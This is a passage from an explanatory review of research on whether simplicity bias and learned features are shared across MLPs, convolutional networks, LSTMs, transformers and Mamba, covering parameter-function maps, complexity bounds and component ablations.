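# Evidence that simplicity bias and learned representations are shared across neural architectures

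## The architectures compared and three meanings of "shared"

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. It does not change the architecture, which specifies which quantities are added together, in what order, and what operations are applied between layers. A few families of architecture are widely used, and networks from different families are often similar after training. They seem to favour simple functions over complicated ones that fit the examples equally well, and they contain detectors for the same features, such as curves in an image.

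The extent of the similarity across architectures matters because most of the evidence comes from a narrow range of networks. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) notes that studies of the inner workings of language models have mostly examined transformers, the family behind most current language models. Many of these studies used toy or small models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou et al., 2024) points out that their findings apply to larger models only if similar structures form there too; otherwise researchers must start again with each model. Designs also keep changing. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) lists several large language models that already mix transformer layers with a newer kind of layer, and predicts that the newer layers will usually be used in such hybrids. An AI safety argument based on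 what neural networks in general tend to learn may therefore need to hold for designs that nobody has built yet.

### Five ways to turn input into output

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest family of architectures. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry of the result, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Every entry of the input connects to every unit of the next layer, so the design does not specify which entries are neighbours.

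A convolutional network, used mostly for images, slides a small grid of weights across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Because the weights stay the same, a grid that detects a vertical edge in one corner can detect one anywhere in the image. Each successive layer combines outputs from the layer before it, so its units cover wider regions of the image.

Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time and carry a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The best-known design is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which adds a memory cell and three gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal. The input gate scales what enters the cell, the forget gate scales what the cell keeps from the previous step, and the output gate scales what leaves. *LSTM* (2015) compares variants against a standard block, in which the output feeds back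 into the block's input and all three gates.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, which can process all positions of a known sequence at once. From the vector at each position an attention layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key measures how well the two match. The layer divides each match by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of the key vectors, and a softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the values' weighted sum:

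Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ) V

A small MLP then processes each position separately. These operations don't depend on word order, so the designers added a code for each position to the input. Attention connects any two positions in a single step, whereas in a recurrent network the number of steps grows with the distance between them.

State-space models return to recurrence. The example here is Mamba, which Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, built without any attention. At each token (a word or piece of a word) it updates a state of fixed size and computes an output from it:

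hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,  yₜ = Cₜhₜ

In earlier state-space models A, B and C were constants, but in Mamba they vary with the current token, so the model can keep some tokens in its state and ignore others. With a state of one number and suitable constants, the update becomes hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ, where gₜ lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate like those long used in recurrent networks. A transformer's attention keeps every earlier token available, which takes more memory and computation as the text grows, whereas Mamba has to compress the past into its state.

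Two other components appear in several families. Normalisation rescales a layer's activations (the numbers its units produce) to keep them in a standard range. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output.

| Family | Attention | Recurrence | Convolution | Gating | Normalisation | Residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | no | no | no | no | optional | optional |
| Convolutional network | no | no | yes | rarely | usually | in ResNets and many later designs |
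| LSTM | no | yes | no | yes | optional | optional, between stacked layers |
| Transformer | yes | no | no | in many recent versions | yes | yes |
| Mamba (2023) | no | yes | short and local | yes | yes | yes |

The entries describe usual practice, and the last row applies to only one version. In Mamba-3, Lahoti and colleagues dropped the short convolution, which earlier researchers had considered essential to recurrent language models. They also alternated Mamba-3 layers with MLP layers, much as a transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers.

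### Testing components instead of families

A finding observed only in transformers may not be specific to them if nobody has looked elsewhere, because transformers share components with other architectures, as the table shows. Residual connections, for example, came from image recognition. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) added them to convolutional networks two years before the transformer existed, in the form y = F(x) + x, where F stands for a few ordinary layers. The paper cites older precedents, including MLPs with a direct linear path from input to output. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) traces the transformer's residual connections to this work, and Gu and Dao used them in Mamba as a standard component.

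The result in each case is a running sum, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Suppose the same features appear in a transformer and in Mamba but not in a plain MLP. Attention cannot be the cause, since Mamba has none. The cause could be the residual stream, normalisation, or the fact that both models process text as a sequence, and we cannot tell which by comparing whole architecture families.

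Even attention is not sharply distinct from other kinds of layer. Lahoti and colleagues write the Mamba-2 layer in matrix form as Y = (L ∘ CBᵀ)X, where C, B and X take the places of queries, keys and values, L is a table of decay factors, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Linear attention, which is a transformer's attention without the softmax, is the simplest layer of this class. Anyone who claims that something "needs attention" should therefore specify whether it needs the softmax, the stored copy of every earlier token, or only some way of weighting one token's contribution by its match with another.

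Changing one component of a network and holding the rest fixed shows what effect that component has. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" did this by comparing networks with the same depth, width and number of weights that differed only in their residual connections. At 18 layers, the connections barely changed the error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs (27.94% without them, 27.88% with them). At 34 layers, they reduced it from 28.54% to 25.03%. The effect of a component can thus depend on the size of the network, so results from small networks may not hold for larger ones.

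A component can also determine which function a network learns. Lahoti and colleagues tested two state-space models, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, on parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Mamba-2 did no better than guessing, while Mamba-3 solved the task completely. The difference came from a rotation that Mamba-3 applies to its state, by an angle that depends on the input. A half-turn for every 1 is enough to track parity. Mamba-3 failed without the rotation, so whether a state-space model learns parity depends on the specific model.

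### Where the universality hypothesis came from

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. For example, the line y = x passes through the training points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and so does the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). At x = 4, the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10. Because both fit the training data exactly, a learner that reliably ends up with the line has a bias towards it. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that score low on some stated measure of complexity.

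Inductive bias concerns a network's outputs, whereas the remaining terms concern its internals. A representation is a layer's pattern of activations for an input. A feature is a direction in the space of those activations that corresponds to one recognisable property, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features or algorithms.

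*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) is an early statement of the idea that separately trained networks learn similar features. The researchers trained four convolutional networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting weights and reached accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of one another. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most closely over the same images. In the first layer, the correlations between these pairs ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The researchers concluded that the networks share a core of features, and that each also has some that the others lack.

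In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the hypothesis its present name and stated it more boldly: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They found detectors for curves, and for places where fine texture meets coarse, in four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet). Only the ResNet has residual connections in He's sense, so these detectors do not depend on them. But all four networks are convolutional, so convolution could still be a cause. The researchers called their evidence anecdotal.

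They also raised a problem with relying on correlations, as Li's group had. A detector for fur and a detector for a dog's body will respond to many of the same photographs, so their activations correlate strongly. But they are different features, and a network can have one without the other.

### Same function, same representation, same algorithm

Universality in this form covers both features and circuits, and it is often discussed alongside simplicity bias, so "shared" can mean three different things. The first is that different architectures prefer the same functions, which a researcher can test using only their outputs on inputs outside the training set. The second is that they learn the same representations, which requires recording and comparing their activations. The third is that they run the same algorithm, meaning that they reach the output through the same intermediate steps. Recordings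 alone can't show this, so a researcher must also alter an intermediate value and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

Two networks can compute the same function using different representations. Suppose the inputs are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the correct output is y = x₃ + ½x₂ + ¼x₁. Network A first computes a running total, s = x₂ + ½x₁, and then y = x₃ + ½s. Network B multiplies the three inputs by ¼, ½ and 1 respectively and adds the products. For the inputs 4, 2 and 1, both give 3. They also agree on every other input, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them. But halfway through, network A holds only s and x₃, here 4 and 1, and x₁ cannot be recovered from those two numbers, whereas network B still holds all three inputs.

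If we widen the middle layer of both networks so that each holds the same four numbers, x₁, x₂, x₃ and s, their activations match exactly on every input, and any measure of representational similarity will give a perfect score. The networks still use different algorithms, though. Network A computes its output from x₃ and s, while network B uses x₁, x₂ and x₃ and gives s a weight of zero. If we then set s to zero by hand, A's output drops from 3 to 1 while B's stays at 3.

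The original, narrow pair is less contrived than it looks. A and B are the two standard ways of running a very simple state-space model, with A = ½ and B = C = 1 in the equations above. Gu and Dao explain that engineers commonly trained the earlier state-space models as one long convolution, like network B, and then generated output with the same weights by recurrence, like network A. (Mamba's weights change from token to token, which rules out the convolution.)

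A stronger claim also doesn't guarantee the weaker ones. *Agent Embeddings* (2018) studied networks that had to balance a pole on a cart. The successful networks chose different actions, one going left where another went right, yet their representations were more alike than those of the unsuccessful networks. So networks can have somewhat similar representations without computing similar functions, at least in one small task.

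### What to compare a similarity score with

An average correlation of 0.7 between the features of a transformer and those of an MLP is nearly useless without two baselines. The seed baseline is the correlation between two transformers that differ only in random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. If it is 0.72, changing the architecture lowered the correlation very little, whereas if it is 0.95, the change lowered it a good deal. The null baseline is the score that unrelated or untrained networks would get by chance. If it is 0.65, hardly any of the 0.7 reflects something both networks learned.

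Wang and colleagues compared a small transformer with a small Mamba model trained on the same text. They extracted features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. For each transformer feature, they found the highest correlation with any Mamba feature. These correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two seeds of the transformer and 0.81 between two dictionaries trained on the same transformer. Of the 0.26 gap between 0.74 and 1, about 0.19 appears even when the transformer is compared with itself, another 0.05 comes with a change of seed, and only 0.02 comes with the change of architecture. This breakdown is rough because it assumes that the three sources add up.

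The null baseline is harder to supply. Wang's group reported a score near zero for individual neurons, the raw units of the two models. But both models were trained, and neurons are different from dictionary features, so the score mainly shows that neurons are the wrong thing to match. There are two reasons to expect chance to score above zero. First, each feature's best match is the largest of over half a million correlations, and the largest of many correlations is seldom near zero. Even the units that Li and colleagues judged to have no counterpart had a best match of about 0.3. Second, the features that matched most closely between the transformer and Mamba were mostly simple ones that fire on a single token, which an untrained network also receives. Some of the 0.74 may therefore come from the shared input rather than from training, and only a run on untrained models would show how much.

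## Simplicity bias in the map from weights to functions

Researchers can test whether untrained networks with different architectures are biased toward the same functions. They draw a network's weights at random, record which function the network computes, and repeat this many times. If some functions appear far more often than others, the network has an inductive bias that does not come from the data or the training algorithm.

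Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, traced this bias to the parameter-function map, which takes a list of weights θ to the function f that the network computes with them. P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[θ computes f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the distribution the weights are drawn from, often a Gaussian centred on zero, and the term in front of it is 1 if θ computes f and 0 otherwise. So P(f) is the probability that weights drawn from p(θ) compute f.

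The map from weights to functions is uneven even for a single unit with one input bit x. Suppose the unit outputs 1 if wx + c is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy x, and flip x. If w and c are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the two constant functions have probability 3/8 each, while copying and flipping have probability 1/8 each. The output depends on the sign of c when x = 0 and on the sign of w + c when x = 1. The function is constant when these signs agree, which happens three times out of four because c contributes to both.

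### Where the simplicity bound comes from

To predict which functions have a high P(f), Valle Pérez and his co-authors used a general result about input-output maps. Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived it in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (2018) from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of its shortest description. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. If a universal computer runs random bits as its program, that shortest program comes up with probability 2^(−K(x)), so x appears with at least that probability. In 1974 Leonid Levin proved that the probability of x is also at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)).

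A neural network is not a universal computer, so Dingle and colleagues needed a weaker argument. Suppose we know the map. We can run it on every input and list each output with its probability. A standard code then gives each output x a codeword about 1 − log₂P(x) bits long, so that probable outputs get short codewords. An output with probability 1/1024, for example, gets 11 bits. Anyone who has the map can recover the output from its codeword, so given the map, its complexity can't be much more than 11 bits. And if the map itself is simple, having it makes little difference to the complexity of x. The result, for a network's functions, is

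P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K now stands for a computable approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the map and the approximation but not on f.

The derivation has five conditions. The map must take much less information to describe than a typical output does. It must have many more inputs than outputs, have a large number of outputs, and be nonlinear. It must also not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which a short program can print but which score as complex on any practical measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions. The parameter-function map can be described by a short procedure that reads the list of weights, puts them into the architecture, and evaluates the network on every input.

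That argument holds for large inputs, but the best-known experiments use functions of seven bits. Any such function can be specified in 128 bits, which is less than a program defining a network would normally take. The theory therefore doesn't strictly apply to these experiments, and their results must be treated as empirical. Dingle and colleagues found that the bound also worked well for other maps on systems too small for the proof to cover.

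They also built a map that violates the first condition. It multiplies a string of 32 bits by a fixed 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s and replaces each result with 0 or 1 according to its sign. Some outputs are far more probable than others, but their probability is unrelated to their complexity, because the matrix adds over a thousand bits of arbitrary detail to the map's description. A layer with fixed random weights is a similar map. The parameter-function map avoids this problem because the weights are its input, not part of its description.

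The bound is only an upper bound, so it rules out functions that are both complex and probable, but a simple function may still be very improbable. It doesn't imply that there is a bias, since a map that makes every output equally likely also satisfies it. Dingle and colleagues found that many outputs lie far below the bound, although most random draws land near it. A follow-up, *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, explains that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs, which are so few that random draws rarely pick them.

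### Measuring the complexity of a function

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so experiments need a substitute. A Boolean function of seven bits gives a 0 or a 1 for each of 2⁷ = 128 inputs, and if we list the inputs in a fixed order, the function becomes a string of 128 bits. Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how well that string compresses. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, each of which is the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. Dingle and colleagues count the words N reading forwards and backwards, and define

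K_LZ = log₂(n) × ½(N_forwards + N_backwards)

for a string of length n, except that a string of all 0s or all 1s scores log₂(n). With n = 128, log₂(n) is 7, so a constant function scores 7. The string 010101… splits into 0, then 1, then a remainder that only repeats what came before. That makes three words in either direction and a score of 21.

The score depends on the order of the inputs, which is not part of the function. In numerical order, the function that returns the last input bit gives the string 010101…, which scores 21. The function that returns the fourth bit gives eight 0s, eight 1s, eight 0s and so on, which takes four words and scores 28, though the function is hardly more complicated. If we shuffle the inputs at random, both functions give patternless strings that barely compress. Valle Pérez and colleagues used numerical order and judged that the choice has a negligible effect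 as long as the ordering is simple.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried other measures, including sensitivity and the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, and found similar patterns. A cruder measure, entropy, depends only on the proportion of 1s among the outputs, so it is low for a function that nearly always gives the same answer and at its maximum for 010101…. Most functions with low entropy also have low Lempel-Ziv complexity, so a network that tended to give the same answer to everything would appear to prefer simple functions. To rule this out, they trained networks only on target functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s in their outputs. The networks still made more errors on targets with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity.

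### What random networks compute

Their main experiment used an MLP with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. The units were ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, Boolean functions of seven bits, and the researchers checked that the network could express almost all of them. They then drew 10⁸ sets of random weights.

Many functions appeared repeatedly in 10⁸ draws, and all the most frequent ones had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. If every function were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be about 1 in 10²³. The function ranked r by frequency had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common function accounted for roughly 1% of all draws. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. If the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, P(f) varies by 39 orders of magnitude. Most of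 that range is extrapolated, because even the largest sample, of 10¹⁰ draws, couldn't measure probabilities below about 10⁻¹⁰.

Sampling whole functions is infeasible for a network that takes photographs as input, so for a four-layer convolutional network, Valle Pérez and colleagues treated a function as a way of labelling 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They drew 250 sets of weights and estimated the probability of each labelling with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that exactly matches a random network with infinitely wide layers. Probability fell with increasing critical sample ratio, which is the share of inputs with a close neighbour that the network labels differently. The finding supports a simplicity bias in convolutional networks, but it relies on a different complexity measure and on an approximation instead of direct counting.

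### How steep the bias has to be

A bias toward simple functions isn't enough to make a network likely to produce one, because complex functions are far more numerous. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that about 2^K functions have complexity K. Their total probability is therefore about 2^K times the probability of each one. The table compares K = 10 with K = 100 for three possible priors, in arbitrary units.

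| If P(f) is proportional to | One function, K = 10 | One function, K = 100 | All functions, K = 10 | All functions, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−K) | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 1 |
| 2^(−K/2) | 2⁻⁵ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁵ = 32 | 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ |
| a constant | 1 | 1 | 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000 | 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ |

With the first prior, the probability of each function falls exactly as fast as the number of functions grows, so every level of complexity is equally likely. With the second, any one function with K = 10 is still 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) times as likely as any one function with K = 100, but a random draw is that many times more likely to have K = 100 than K = 10.

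The difference matters once there are training data. Suppose the target function has K = 10 and we keep only the networks that give the right answer on 64 of the 128 inputs. A function unrelated to the target passes with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. With the first prior, all the wrong functions that pass have a total weight of about 2⁻⁵⁷, against 2⁻¹⁰ for the target, so the target wins easily. With the second prior, the wrong functions that pass have a total weight of 2 or 3, against 1/32 for the target. The target's chance is then only about 1%. (This ignores functions that resemble the target, which would also pass more often than chance and would make few errors.)

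Mingard and colleagues tested the idea on networks whose simplicity bias they could adjust. They used an MLP with ten layers of 40 tanh units, which squash any number into the range −1 to 1, and drew the weights from a bell curve of width σ. Small weights put such networks in an ordered regime, where different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, while large weights put them in a chaotic regime, where even similar inputs end up unrelated. A preprint version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), includes a proof that in an infinitely wide and deep tanh network, the outputs for different inputs become independent coin flips as σ grows without limit, so every function is equally likely.

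The researchers compared σ = 1 with σ = 8, using 10⁸ samples of weights. At σ = 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of Lempel-Ziv complexity, as in the first row of the table. At σ = 8, most of the probability was on complex functions. Yet the σ = 8 network also had a strong simplicity bias in the ordinary sense, because its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

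They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither network made errors on those inputs, and tested them on the other 64. This leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, and picking one at random does no better than guessing on the test inputs. On simple targets, the σ = 1 network made far fewer errors than the σ = 8 network. It also tended to learn functions simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network tended to learn more complex ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

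The bias in P(f) seems to explain the errors better than the alternative, that large weights might have made the network harder to train well. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results from random networks alone. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity by an estimate of how well functions at that level fit the training data. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks at both settings. In a rougher version of the experiment on images, MLPs of tanh units also made more errors on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 as σ increased.

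The two networks had the same architecture but very different simplicity biases. Whether two architecture families differ or agree can therefore depend on σ, the width of the distribution their weights were drawn from. The bias of ReLU networks barely changes with σ, which suggests that the activation function also affects the bias.

### Why simplicity helps only with structured data

A standard objection is the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over every possible target function, all learners have the same error rate on inputs they haven't seen, which is 50% for yes-or-no answers. In the seven-bit case, every target has a counterpart that agrees with it on the 64 training inputs and gives the opposite answer on each of the other 64, so any unseen input a learner gets right for one target it gets wrong for the other. A bias towards simplicity therefore can't help on average, and a network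 that beats chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on others.

Mingard and colleagues' preprint reports that trained networks can do worse than chance on parity, the function that indicates whether the number of ones in the input is odd. This is a problem for a loose statement of simplicity bias, since the rule for parity is short. Evidently, these networks do not favour every function with a short description, and the upper bound does not require them to.

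The usual reply to the theorem is that real tasks are not drawn evenly from all possible functions. Nearly all functions are close to maximally complex, so expecting a target to be even somewhat simpler rules out most of them. The preprint cites estimates that MNIST's handwritten digits vary along about 15 effective dimensions, although each image has 784 pixels, and that CIFAR-10 images vary along about 35 out of 3,072. These figures support the reply only indirectly, because they describe the images, while the bias concerns the function from images to labels.

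A better test is whether networks with random weights are more likely to produce the real labels than scrambled ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the probability that such a network would reproduce every label in a training set of 10,000 images. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones, both for a convolutional network and for an MLP, and on three image datasets. So, at least for these tasks, both families have a bias that suits the data before any training.

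### Does training follow the same bias?

Large networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than by drawing random weights until some fit. SGD repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. It could itself be strongly biased toward certain functions, in which case we could infer little about trained networks from P(f).

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared two probabilities for a function f and a training set S. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that a network trained on S ends up computing f. P_B(f|S) is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, given that it fits S perfectly. By Bayes' rule, if f fits S, P_B(f|S) equals P(f) divided by the total probability of all functions that fit S, so it preserves any bias in P(f).

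The researchers tested three families:

- **MLPs.** One had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and learned from MNIST (odd or even digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in two groups). Another had three hidden layers of 256 units and learned from Ionosphere, a small set of radar measurements.
- **Convolutional networks.** These had one convolutional layer with 32 filters and a dense layer of 1,024 units, with or without max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch) and normalisation. They learned from Fashion-MNIST.
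- **An LSTM.** It had 256 outputs followed by a dense layer of 512 units, and learned to tell positive from negative film reviews on the website IMDb.

A function here is a set of binary labels for a small test set of 50 or 100 items. With 100 items there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. The researchers trained the MLP on 10,000 MNIST digits a million times, and drew a million samples from the matching Gaussian process to estimate P_B. For the most frequent functions, the probability under SGD and the estimated P_B usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process.

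Some overlap was inevitable, because both methods were over 98% accurate and any two accurate classifiers agree on most images. But there are 166,751 ways to make at most three errors on 100 images, so accuracy alone would not make both methods concentrate on the same few hundred of them.

The agreement was looser for the LSTM, where Mingard and colleagues had only 10,000 training runs and describe the correlation as reasonable. It also weakened when the data had less structure. After they randomised 20% of the MNIST training labels, the functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the probability under random sampling, but only 24.3% under training. The trained networks also made more than twice as many errors as the randomly sampled ones (13.4% against 5.8%). The researchers propose that training follows P(f) when one function's share of weight space is vastly larger than another's,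 and that other influences take over when the shares are closer.

Training settings also affect error, but they have a smaller effect. With one common variant of SGD, the MLP's average error on MNIST rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size went from 32 to 512. That difference matters in practice, but it is small compared with the gap that P(f) explains, which is between either figure and the 50% error that a learner with no bias would get.

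### Which architectures the evidence covers

The experiments by Valle Pérez, Mingard and their co-authors cover the five families very unevenly.

| Family | Random networks, all seven-bit functions | Random-network probabilities on real data | Comparison with trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | yes | yes | images and radar data |
| Convolutional network | no | yes, by approximation | images |
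| LSTM | no | yes, by approximation | film reviews only |
| Transformer | no | no | no |
| State-space model | no | no | no |

For transformers and state-space models, this line of work offers only an extrapolation from the bound. A transformer or a Mamba model is as easy to describe as an MLP, so its parameter-function map should meet the same conditions, and complex functions should have a low P(f). But the bound also holds for a map with no bias. Sampling from each design is the only way to find out whether P(f) is skewed towards simple functions and whether it falls as steeply as 2^(−K). Mingard and colleagues are also cautious about large language models, and suggest that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds.

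Theory gives some reason to expect the bias to be widespread. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink studied machines in which every node computes a Boolean function of all the nodes in the layer below, and found that their outputs become exponentially biased towards simple ones as the number of layers grows. Stacking layers might therefore be enough by itself to produce the bias. But in tanh networks with large weights, extra depth drives the network further into chaos and weakens the bias.

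Quantum neural networks are a clearer counterexample. They are quantum circuits with adjustable settings that act as weights. Pointing (2024), in *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, proved that with one standard way of feeding in the data, a circuit that can express every Boolean function has no bias towards any of them. Two other ways gave a bias towards low entropy only. A fourth gave a bias towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity, but the circuit could not then compute parity, even for three bits. A circuit can therefore have a short description and many adjustable settings without having the bias that Valle Pérez found in MLPs.

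Two families that both have a simplicity bias may still favour different simple functions. For example, "return the first bit" and "return the last bit" both have a Lempel-Ziv complexity of 21, and the bound allows one architecture to favour the first and another the second. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* gives a small example on Fashion-MNIST, where adding max-pooling to a convolutional network noticeably raised the probability of the most accurate labelling found, in both random and trained networks.

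## Which components create the bias

Mingard's tanh networks were biased towards complex functions once their weights were large, while the bias of ReLU networks barely changed. This suggests that simplicity bias comes from particular components rather than from neural networks in general. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neural Redshift* by changing one component of a small MLP at a time and measuring the complexity of the functions that random weights produce. They concluded that every architecture is biased towards some level of complexity, and that this level is low in popular architectures because of the components they share.

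### Scoring a random network

Most of these networks take two numbers between −1 and 1 and return one number. Teney and colleagues drew the weights from a range commonly used at the start of training, then ran each network on a grid of 64 × 64 points. The outputs form a greyscale image, in which a simple function looks like a smooth gradient and a very complex one looks like television static.

The main score is based on Fourier frequency. A Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, where k is a wave's frequency (how many times it rises and falls across the image) and |f̃(k)| is its size. The score is the average frequency, weighted by size:

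C(f) = Σ |f̃(k)| k / Σ |f̃(k)|

Suppose a function consists of a wave with frequency 2 and size 1, plus a wave with frequency 10 and size 0.1. Its score is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.1)/(1 + 0.1), or about 2.7. If both waves have size 1, the score is 6. A single wave of frequency 6 also scores 6, so a mixture of low and high frequencies can get the same score as a medium one. The researchers checked that the frequencies in their random networks always clustered around a single peak, so a medium score is unlikely to come from such a mixture.

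A second score replaces the waves with polynomials of increasing order. The third is Lempel-Ziv complexity, calculated after rounding the outputs to ten levels. The three scores agreed closely. The first two are practical only for networks with very few inputs, since a grid with 64 points per input has over 10¹⁸ points when there are ten inputs.

Frequency here describes the function, not the data. A photograph with many sharp edges contains high frequencies, but a classifier is a high-frequency function only if its output often changes between similar photographs.

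### What each component does

Virtually every random ReLU network computed a simple function, whatever its depth and the size of its weights. Weight size matters little because doubling a ReLU's input simply doubles its output. In a network with one hidden layer, doubling that layer's weights and constants therefore stretches the output without changing its shape. By contrast, doubling the input to a tanh unit makes its curve steeper, so large weights turn it into almost a step function.

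ReLU networks can still compute complex functions. Two ReLU units can compute T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Ten such layers stacked together produce a function with 512 peaks. But this requires precise weights in every layer, which random sampling almost never produces.

The table gives the effect of each component in random MLPs and the families that commonly use it.

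| Component | Effect on complexity | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | low at any depth or weight size | MLPs, convolutional networks |
| GELU, Swish (smooth variants of ReLU) | low, rising slightly with depth and weight size | transformers, Mamba |
| Tanh, sine, Gaussian | rises steeply with depth and weight size | tanh in LSTMs; the others are rare |
| Layer normalisation | removes the effect of weight size | transformers; Mamba uses it or a close variant |
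| Residual connections | lower it for every activation function | ResNets, transformers, Mamba |
| Multiplicative gating | raises it, even with ReLU | LSTMs, Mamba, many recent transformers |
| More layers | raise it, except with plain ReLU | all |
| More units per layer | no effect | all |

In a deep network without residual connections, each layer distorts the output of the one before, and the distortions compound. Residual connections counteract this effect of depth by carrying much of the input through the whole network unchanged. Gating has the opposite effect because multiplication creates new frequencies. For example, sin(kx) × sin(kx) equals ½ − ½cos(2kx), which contains a wave of twice the original frequency.

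A separate group, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), obtained similar results for two of these components in *SimBa*. They were designing networks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. They used a Fourier score like Teney's, averaged over 100 sets of random weights. Residual connections and layer normalisation each made an MLP's functions simpler, and combining them had a larger effect.

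The designs with a stronger simplicity bias also did better after training. On difficult simulated tasks such as controlling a humanoid body, residual connections raised the average reward by 50 points, layer normalisation raised it by 150, and the full design raised it by 550. But residual connections and layer normalisation also make networks easier to train, so simplicity bias may not account for all of the gain.

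### A network without the bias

To test whether any network that gradient descent can train would end up with a simplicity bias, Teney and colleagues built a network whose weights are the terms of a Fourier series. It has one hidden layer of sine units, each with a fixed frequency, and training changes only the size and phase of each wave. With random weights, every frequency is equally strong on average, so the function looks like white noise.

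The researchers trained this network on 40% of a photograph's pixels to predict each pixel's brightness from its position. It learned those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the others looked random. If all frequencies are equally likely, one pixel's brightness doesn't help predict the next pixel's. An ordinary ReLU network trained on the same pixels smoothed over fine details but filled in the missing pixels sensibly.

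So a network can be trainable, flexible and easy to describe, and still have no preference for low frequencies, as the simplicity bound allows.

### What remains after training

The differences between architectures partly survive training. In the photograph experiment, Teney and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of trained networks, which keeps the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units kept some of the complexity they had learned, so part of it must have been in the sizes of the weights. Training also made a few weights much larger than the rest. Training can therefore shift a tanh network's bias towards complexity, while a ReLU network keeps its initial bias.

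A bias towards simplicity can also make a network fail. The researchers gave MLPs a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15 and asked whether their sum, divided by M, leaves a remainder of at most M/2. As the sum increases by 1, the answers for M = 4 repeat the pattern yes, yes, yes, no. For M = 10, the pattern is six yeses followed by four noes. The answers therefore alternate at a higher frequency when M is smaller.

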